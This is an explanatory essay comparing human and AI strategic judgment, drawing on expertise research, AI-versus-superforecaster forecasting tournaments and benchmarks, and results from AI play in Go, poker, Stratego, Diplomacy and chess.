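Building a formula for a decision requires a body of similar past cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that stay roughly the same. A bank deciding on personal loans has all three, and Kahneman and Klein think algorithms should make that decision. A company considering its one large acquisition of the decade has none of them, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a formula could have run a company. The evidence that people lose accuracy through inconsistency when the cues are weak still applies to strategy.

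Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is closer to strategy. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years. For each question, according to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, the experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain at the next election. They made some 28,000 predictions, and Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same.

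Around that average, accuracy differed widely between two styles of thinking. Tetlock called experts who explained the world through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7 percent. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them, apparently because knowing more helped them defend their big idea.

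Accounts differ on how non-experts compared with the experts. Kahneman and Klein write that the experts did no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, whereas Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reads Tetlock's book as showing that experts were bad and others were worse. They may have different groups of non-experts in mind. Either way, the human standard for long-range political prediction was low in 2005, though later forecasting tournaments found people who did much better on questions about the nearer future.

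### When experience produces skill

Some experts have very good judgment. Nurses in neonatal intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive. Fire commanders usually thought of a single plan, mentally tested whether it would work, and were right to trust it. Klein, who had spent his career studying cases like these, and Kahneman, who had spent his studying errors, set out to find what separates good expert judgment from bad.

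Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for skilled judgment. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building shows signs before it collapses, but there are almost no signs of where a share price will go next, because traders would already have acted on them. Poker is regular enough despite the luck involved, because the better bet wins more often. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that skill at decisions emerges only under conditions like these.

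A person's confidence is no substitute for checking the conditions, because it depends largely on how coherent a story is, and a story based on little evidence can be very coherent. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and made his predictions come true.

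Applied to the director, the conditions give a mixed result.

| Part of the decision | Are there regularities to learn? | When does she find out how she did? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting events | Often over months, rarely over decades | When the event happens or fails to |
| Predicting what follows from an action | Yes for familiar experiments, fewer for new ones | Soon for the option she took, never for the others |
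| Anticipating opponents | Many in a game with fixed rules, fewer in a scientific race | After each game, or after years in a race |
| Allocating resources over years | Some | After years, with luck mixed in |
| Choosing the problem | Some | After years, and never for the problems she passed over |
| Setting the ends | There is no outcome to predict | No result can show that the ends were right |

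In McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions*, an interviewer asked Kahneman and Klein about entering a market, buying a company and investing in research. Klein said that none of these decisions is made in a highly regular environment, but that all have enough structure to make an executive's intuition worth hearing and then testing. Kahneman was more worried about overconfidence. An executive can feel sure that a product is promising without having asked whether a competitor is already ahead with it, which is a failure to anticipate an opponent.

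Kahneman also thought that companies tend to promote lucky risk takers. People who take chances that reasonable people would refuse, and happen to win, gain a reputation for judgment because in hindsight their gut feeling looks wise. If he is right, a senior executive's track record is weak evidence of skill, and it may be easier than it sounds for AI to do better than the people now in charge.

### Outcomes, experts and AI graders

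To compare people with AI, a tester has to decide what counts as good judgment. An outcome-scored test, such as Tetlock's, compares judgments with what later happened. It doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of the reasoning, but it rewards luck. In the earlier example of opportunity costs, the AI was right 70 percent of the time and the person 60 percent. If each made ten independent decisions, the person would still finish ahead about 24 percent of the time, and they would tie about 17 percent of the time. Each would have to make more than 100 decisions before the person's chance of finishing ahead fell below 5 percent, which would take over 25 years for a director who chose one project a quarter.

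Testers therefore prefer questions that are plentiful and whose answers will be known within weeks or months. Such questions are much more like the director's question about her grant than her question about which problem the lab should work on for the next five years. A short test can also penalize good strategy, since a lab that spends a year building an instrument will look idle until the instrument works.

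An agreement-scored test compares judgments with the opinions or rubrics of human experts. It can cover long-range plans and choices about which problems to work on, because nobody has to wait for results, but the experts may be wrong. The rule that predicted more of the same was slightly more accurate than Tetlock's experts, yet it would have lost points wherever it differed from them if it had been scored by agreement. A test that counts matches with experts' answers can't show that an AI is better than the experts. If the experts rate anonymous answers instead, the AI can outscore people, but the ratings still measure only how good an answer looks to an expert.

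Researchers who study experts often identify them by asking their colleagues, and Kahneman and Klein accept this where the consensus reflects real success. The method is more reliable for firefighters, who can see how far fires spread under different captains, than for executives, whose colleagues have less to go on. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that by the time people reach high positions, they are good at making others confident in their judgment, even when that judgment has no strong basis.

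Some tests use another AI as the grader, which makes it cheap enough to grade thousands of long plans, more than any panel of executives would read. But the grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing, especially if it is closely related to the model under test. In a contest between people and AI, this bias would help the AI whether or not its plans were better. A rubric written by experts leaves the grader less room to reward style, but any errors in the rubric also affect the scores. Testers can check a grader by having it rate old decisions whose results they know, though this check can overstate the grader's judgment if those results were in its training data.

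## Forecasting: predicting events

Testers can score predictions of events more easily than any other part of the laboratory director's decision. They can ask a person and an AI on the same day whether her funder will renew the grant, then compare their answers with what happens. Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose benchmark Tetlock co-designed, have both run such tests since 2024.

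These tests set a higher human standard than Tetlock's study of experts did. Metaculus uses ten professionals chosen for their record on its site. The FRI uses superforecasters, people who have ranked among the most accurate forecasters in large tournaments.

### How testers score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, gives an example in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). The day before the Democrat Josh Turek won in Iowa, Good Judgment put his chance of winning at 52 percent, while prices on Polymarket, a betting market, put it at 43 percent.

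| | Chance given to Turek | Brier score, as he won | Brier score if he had lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 52% | 0.48² = 0.230 | 0.52² = 0.270 |
| Polymarket | 43% | 0.57² = 0.325 | 0.43² = 0.185 |

Somebody who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.25 if she says 90 percent.

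Across 16 Senate races, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming the Democrat won Alaska, where votes were still being counted. Iowa accounts for about two-fifths of that gap. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket in the Democrats in Ohio and Michigan, who both won, so a small national swing to the Republicans could have put Polymarket ahead. Because all 16 races were part of one election, they are much weaker evidence than 16 unrelated questions would be.

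Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, where higher is better. A head-to-head score compares the probabilities that two sides gave to the actual outcome. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of their ratio. In Iowa, the superforecasters would have scored about 19 points against Polymarket. A peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question, so zero is average and forecasters aren't penalized for choosing hard questions. Under both scores, a forecaster can lose more points from one confident mistake than they gain from many good answers. A forecaster who gave 1 percent to something that happened would lose 391 points to one who gave it 50 percent.

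### How a forecasting system works

A forecasting system, or bot, is software built around one or more language models to answer questions such as whether OpenAI will file to sell shares to the public by a certain date. The system that led the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in July 2026 comes from the company Cassi AI. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how it works.

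1. A model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. It might ask whether OpenAI has hired banks, and how long other companies took to file after doing so.
2. The scaffold runs the searches and retrieves current material.
3. It filters out whatever is irrelevant or out of date. An old rumor about the filing would go at this point.
4. Several models read what is left, and each produces a forecast with its reasoning.
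5. Another model analyzes the reasoning and settles on a final probability.

Other systems replace the last step with simple arithmetic, such as taking the median. Many then recalibrate, correcting the probabilities for errors in the system's past forecasts. If events it forecast at 90 percent have happened only 80 percent of the time, its next forecast of 90 percent is lowered to 80. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that recalibration improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Some builders also cap their forecasts so that a misread news story cannot lead to a badly wrong forecast of 99 percent.

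Metaculus runs much simpler bots for comparison. They search the news, forecast five times with the same page of instructions and combine the answers. The instructions tell the model to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. They also remind it that the world usually changes slowly, which Tetlock's experts tended to overlook.

Until 2025 these simple bots did about as well as bots with elaborate scaffolds, provided they used a leading model. In fall 2025, however, the five best scaffolded bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question, which the synthesis equates to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The prizewinners averaged about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the rest, and the 15 best bots spent about $1.40 per question. Building such a system doesn't require a large company,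 since hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Many early claims that AI had matched top forecasters came from backtests, in which a system "predicts" events that have already happened. The model's training data may include the outcome, or its searches may return articles written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one such claim, which was based on 177 old Metaculus questions and failed to replicate on a different set.

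Metaculus avoids the problem by asking about the future. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the fifth tournament in its series, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions about events due between January and May 2026. The questions covered subjects from elections to the price of gasoline. The ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus had drawn largely at random. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on the other questions, because using the shared questions would have favored bots that happened to be lucky on them.

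The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and calculated a head-to-head score. A negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
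|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), and its interval follows from his reported p-value of 0.935. The seasons are not perfectly comparable. For example, Metaculus's bot "team" in Q4 2024 was a single bot.

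On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1 percent less. The bots made no visible progress over the first four seasons, and Metaculus notes that their true level might have been −15 throughout. Nearly all the improvement appeared between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. By then builders had both newer models and better scaffolds, and the tournament provides no way to separate their effects. The makers of the best bots in Metaculus's spring survey all reported using GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model.

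Neither 2026 result proves that the teams are equal. The summer interval is consistent with either team leading by up to about six points, but not with a lead close to the 20 points of a year earlier.

The professionals did better than the bots on 64 percent of the spring questions, usually by a small margin. Many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which erased most of the professionals' lead. The bots did better on questions with numeric answers and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

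People had a clearer lead over bots as individuals than as teams. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. In summer, professionals took the top four places but only six of the top ten. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Combining forecasts helps because different bots make different mistakes, but it stops helping when the added bots are weak. A team of all 274 bots in summer scored −12.08. The professionals could read one another's forecasts before finalizing their own, so their individual scores probably include some of the benefit of working as a team.

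Nor were the professionals a sample of unaided human judgment, because they use language models in their work too.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have risen quickly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, open to anyone, in which people and bots answer the same 50 or 60 questions. A bot came 25th in a cup that ended in June 2025. In the next cup, the startup Mantic's system came eighth out of 549, making it the first bot to reach the top ten. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from another startup, Preseen, came third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the cup for the first time that summer.

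A win in the cup is weaker evidence than the near-ties in FutureEval. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) quotes Wilson, who was cautious about Mantic's eighth place because there were only 60 questions and most entrants were amateurs. Many entrants also answer few questions, which inflates the rank of anyone who answers them all. In the spring 2026 cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, but it also ranked 33rd against just the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. With so few questions, the winner of a large field, whether a person or a program, is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

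The results have changed at least one skeptic's mind. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks they are now close, though he has since worked with Preseen and so has an interest in the answer. He still believes that AI generally has worse judgment than people because it lacks their tacit sense of how things tend to go, but he now thinks that sense matters less in forecasting than he had believed. He argues that people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take them too long, and that an AI can do that analysis. For one cup question, for example, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

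If de Neufville is right, some of what people call judgment is a shortcut, and its value depends on how hard it is to do the work it skips. An AI could then match people at a strategic task without doing it the way they do. He also reports that the agents still can't read some web pages, sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

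### Parity on ForecastBench

The FRI's benchmark, ForecastBench, has 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The rest are market questions, taken from betting markets and forecasting sites. The FRI adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

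*How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found superforecasters still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The update also cites a podcast on which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

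Nine months later the FRI announced that several systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was around 15 percent. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and a real human lead over the xAI and Google DeepMind systems remains quite possible.

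Results differed between dataset and market questions. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and in July 17 submissions placed above the superforecasters in the FRI's preliminary ranking, which uses only dataset questions. These questions suit AI because they mostly involve looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened. The FRI considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions in July, the first time a named AI system had done so.

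Good Judgment objected within days. It sells human forecasts, so it gains if clients doubt the result, but its arguments can be checked. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and have not competed since. Every later AI system is therefore compared with those 2024 forecasts, using a statistical adjustment for differences between the old questions and the new. The FRI itself warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their normal method.

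Good Judgment also thinks the questions are unlike those its clients ask. The FRI's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can use sports and climate records to answer such questions, which makes them much more like dataset questions than the name "market questions" suggests.

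The objections about the baseline are sound, but they apply much less to FutureEval, where professionals answered the same new questions as the bots and could discuss them. Good Judgment cited Metaculus to support its case, noting that the professionals had won every comparison "by a large margin". That was out of date within six weeks, when Wilson (2026) published the spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. In two tests with different weaknesses, the best systems are now about level with the best people, so the frozen baseline is unlikely to explain all of the FRI's finding. The FRI has announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would replace that baseline.

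### Copying the market

One of Good Judgment's objections is that AI systems may be copying market prices. A system that repeats a good price will score well without any judgment of its own. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, and in an earlier analysis FRI found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had been shown.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this on 423,396 forecasts. ForecastBench scores a market question by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. On the 57 of their market questions that had been settled, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's system has a difference of −0.0220, but on different questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market,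 and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests.

Dominus says the 442 lost to the price they had been shown, which is slightly unfair to them. The market score in this test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days later than the price the forecasters saw and somewhat more accurate. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries did no better than they would have by copying the price they saw, which is an easier standard.

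Cassi's system and the superforecasters were the only two entries that came close to beating the market convincingly. Dominus argues that both deserve a test without the correction, because other people had named them in advance. That argument works less well for Cassi than for the superforecasters, because the FRI had named Cassi's system for topping the same leaderboard, on many of the same questions.

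The FRI also runs its own basic models with and without the price. On an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, so the models' adjustments lowered the score. These models are much simpler than Cassi's system and have no access to news. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some wrote that they had relied on them. In the parity finding, therefore, both sides started from a crowd's opinion and may have improved on it slightly.

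The Financial Times tested whether an AI could identify where the market was wrong about the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the backtest compared a forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on decisions since November 2024, with controls to keep later information out. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations show why. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices. The newspaper concluded that the system did not yet have the judgment to identify the market's errors.

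According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90 for a time. They were right, but forecasting 100 percent instead of 92 improves the Brier score by only 0.006. The Federal Reserve makes about eight of these decisions a year, so the whole test covers fewer than 20. The results are suggestive evidence of a human advantage, but they come from Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' forecasts.

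Copying market prices matters more for strategy than these small differences in score suggest. Where a market exists, a company can read the price for free. It needs a forecaster for questions nobody is betting on, such as whether a rival laboratory will publish first, where a system that depends on prices would have nothing to copy. Copying is less of a concern in FutureEval, because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, but a bot that searches the web can still find any betting market on the same event.

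### Conditional and causal questions

These tests mostly ask whether something will happen. Decisions usually depend more on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. The director cares less about whether the new approach will work by summer than about whether it will if she moves two researchers to it. Betting markets have done little with such questions, partly because they have to refund every bet when the condition is not met.

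Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers conditional forecasting the main open question now that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the FRI had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were gradually improving but still worse than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. The FRI is working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within months. Several forecasting companies already sell conditional forecasts, although nobody has yet shown how accurate they are.

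Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a decision maker. Suppose the director asks whether her lab will publish less this year if it abandons the old method. The answer may well be yes, because she would abandon the method only if it was already failing, but that doesn't mean abandoning it would reduce the lab's output. In Alexander's example, voters may elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a Democratic victory can predict a bad economy without causing it.

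The director needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen under each choice with everything else held fixed. One way to approximate it is to forecast the outcome under many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the choice. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. Asking people for that many probabilities would be impractical, but an AI can supply them for a modest fee. The method works only if the list of factors includes the ones that matter, and Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

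Such a study can hardly use real events, because only one of the choices is ever tried. The FRI therefore uses *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game as often as they like, changing one thing each time and playing on to measure what the change caused. Real decisions are harder to forecast than a game. But if AI systems lose much more accuracy than people do when questions change from ordinary to causal, that difference might appear in both settings.

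If people keep an advantage in forecasting, predicting the effects of their own actions is a likely place for it, because this is a larger part of strategy than predicting elections. The evidence for the advantage is a test on models that are now old and the opinion of experts who are waiting for a new test.

### Long horizons, sparse data and the choice of question

Strategic plans run for years, while FutureEval questions close within a season. Many questions in these tests are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. Half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100. A director's five-year plan depends on events that are much less certain.

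The tests can't show that people are better at long-range forecasts either. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Forecasters earn their reputations largely on questions that resolve quickly, and that record doesn't guarantee skill at slower ones. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it did. One such miss proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't agree that forecasters have a special problem with AI.

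If de Neufville is right that AI's advantage comes from exhaustive research, questions with sparse data should be harder for AI than the questions in these tests, because research helps most when there are past cases to find. Good Judgment reports that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, and that it has not found language models equal to its superforecasters on such questions. It concedes that the sample is small, and it publishes no scores for the comparison. Predicting which startups will succeed is a partial exception, because investors' records supply many past cases.

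AI forecasts cost less than human ones on all these questions. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, while the bots in Metaculus's tournaments cost a dollar or two. A co-director of RAND's forecasting initiative said in 2025 that people would need months just to make initial forecasts on all the topics his organization follows. By the logic of comparative advantage, a small human lead in accuracy would justify hiring people for a few very large decisions and using AI for the rest.

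In every test described here, somebody else chose the question, but a strategist has to decide what is worth predicting. Economists measure a question's worth by its value of information, which is how much knowing the answer is expected to improve a decision. In the earlier example, knowing whether the new approach could work raised the director's average payoff from 10 to 13, so that question is worth 3. Even a perfect forecast of her grant renewal is worth nothing to this decision if she would make the same plan either way. In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute applied this kind of analysis to sets of questions about AI.

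De Neufville thinks that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. An executive can seldom decide what to do from a single probability, because she also needs to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances. Human teams are too slow and expensive to explore many alternatives with her, but an AI can keep answering her follow-up questions. AI also already helps choose the questions to forecast. Cassi's system writes its own sub-questions, and Good Judgment uses AI to help generate questions for its superforecasters, although it still gets its topics from people who have decisions to make.

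## Strategy games and simulated conflict

A laboratory director and her rivals try to guess each other's next moves, whereas a funder deciding whether to renew a grant ignores forecasts of its decision. Games are the easiest place to test how rivals anticipate each other, because they have opponents and a clear winner, and the same players can meet a hundred times.

Programs built specifically for chess, Go, poker or Stratego have beaten the best human players. General language models, which lack this specialized training, have played chess and poker much worse than those programs.

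### Self-play and search

Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. No computer can check every possible continuation, so a player has to estimate who is ahead long before the end. According to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, the company DeepMind became famous in 2016 when its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo won the match four games to one.

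AlphaGo used neural networks, which are programs that learn their behavior from examples. One network suggested promising moves, and another estimated the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, a search procedure followed the suggested moves several turns ahead, evaluated the positions it reached and picked the move that came out best. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on games between strong human players, then improved it through self-play, in which a program plays against versions of itself and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. A successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by self-play alone.

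Estimating the long-term worth of a Go position is close to what people mean by strategic judgment. Go also meets Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for acquiring such judgment: a regular environment and plenty of clear feedback. A computer can get far more of that feedback than a person can.

### Hidden information

Go players see the whole board, but companies and armies hide much of what they have. When information is hidden, a player's actions reveal something about what she knows. Suppose a poker player in the last round of betting has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the pot holds $100. If she bets $100 only with the unbeatable hand, her opponent will learn to fold every time. If she sometimes bluffs, he has to decide whether to risk $100 to win $200. Calling and folding are equally good for him when exactly a third of her bets are bluffs, so at that rate he can't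 take advantage of her.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy does as well as possible against the strongest possible opponent.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus for six-player poker, where equilibrium play doesn't guarantee that a player will at least break even on average, as it does in two-player poker. Pluribus developed a basic strategy by playing against copies of itself and, after each hand, raising the probability of actions that would have done better. During a game, it refined this strategy by searching a few moves ahead. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports that Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, and won about 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the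 two forced bets that start a hand) per hand. Training cost about $150 in computing.

The board game Stratego hides much more information from its players than poker does. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and learns the rank of an enemy piece only when two pieces fight. A poker opponent can hold 1,326 different hands, while a Stratego opponent can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, which is too many for the search methods used in poker.

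*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego without search. In games like Stratego, ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as when a rock-paper-scissors player switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepNash instead used a learning rule that steers play toward an equilibrium. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and reached third place in the all-time ranking.

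The best human Stratego players stayed ahead of AI until *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos. The program brought back search, with the help of a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos generates likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves under each one, and adjusts its choice based on the results. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier industrial efforts cost millions and did not produce a superhuman player.

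AI can also beat top human players at strategy games played in real time. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a war game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Negotiation

Unlike poker and Stratego, Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, requires players to have allies to win. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. Self-play is less useful here, because a program that has only played with copies of itself may develop habits that human partners don't understand or trust.

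*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program built by researchers at Meta. One part of the program predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, and chose a plan. A language model trained on messages from human games then wrote messages that fitted the plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game. Cicero played strongly, but this result is much weaker evidence than a win over a champion would be.

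### Language models at the same games

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3652 in April 2026, and that no language model is known to play at competition level by reasoning in words. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), which covered more than 50 models, OpenAI's o3 on its low reasoning setting achieved a beginner's rating of 758 against chess programs.

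*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had models available in February 2026 play chess against one another, with 40 games per pair. Each model saw the position and the previous moves but no list of legal moves, and lost the game after four illegal attempts in a row. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1325 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 933 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The scale sets the weakest model at zero, so these scores are not comparable with human ratings. The models were about equal in the opening and differed more in the middle of the game, perhaps because books cover openings so thoroughly.

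This shows that skill at other intellectual work does not necessarily carry over to planning against an opponent. It does not mean that people have an advantage over AI at chess, since an agent with the right tools could run Stockfish.

Poker shows in more detail what goes wrong. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested language models at two-player poker against a program that *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) describes as superhuman. They also wrote a scaffold containing advice from experienced high-stakes players for about 60 betting situations. It reads the cards, retrieves the relevant advice and narrows the options, and the model chooses from those that remain.

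| Player | Loss per hand with ordinary instructions | Loss per hand with the expert scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |
| Slumbot, an older poker program | 194 ± 41 | |

The losses are in thousandths of a big blind, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750. Li and colleagues think the models know the principles of poker but apply the wrong one to a given hand. Some errors are cruder, such as when Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours and described its hand as worthless. Even so, GPT-5.5 without any expert advice lost less than Slumbot, a past winner of the main computer poker competition.

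The scaffold cut losses by 49 to 61 percent, which suggests that much of the experts' judgment can be captured in writing. *Taste Is Not a Moat* made the same argument about marketers' taste. These figures don't show how the models would do against human professionals.

Longer games expose a similar gap between knowledge and action. *CivBench* (2026) is designed to measure it in Civilization VI, a game about building an empire over thousands of years. *SAGA* (2026) divides running a civilization among six specialist controllers under one planner. It outscored five other language-model agents on average, and it was the only one significantly ahead of all the others at developing cities, which was the first investment the others sacrificed. Human executives also make the strategic mistake of neglecting slow investments, so a comparison with people would be especially useful here.

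*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) evaluated 16 general language models at Diplomacy, with selected models playing France in 20 games each. Its score combines how long a player survives, how much territory it holds and how early it wins. The score can rank models, but Cicero's league result remains better evidence of how well AI plays against people.

### Adapting to an opponent

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six language models from 2024 and early 2025 the same tasks that earlier studies had given people. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played three 50-round games against each of two simple bots. After a win or a loss, each bot followed its rule 80 percent of the time. The first bot's rule was to repeat a winning move and, after a loss, switch to the move that beats its last one. The second bot's rule was to repeat a losing move and, after a win, switch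 to the move that its last one beats.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if both betray. Cooperation makes more sense when another round is likely, because the other player can retaliate for a betrayal.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead in wins over the first bot | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Average lead in wins over the second bot | +6.4 | −6.4 |
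| Cooperation with no chance of another round | 9% | 33% |
| Cooperation with a 50% chance | 27% | 38% |
| Cooperation with a 75% chance | 38% | 38% |

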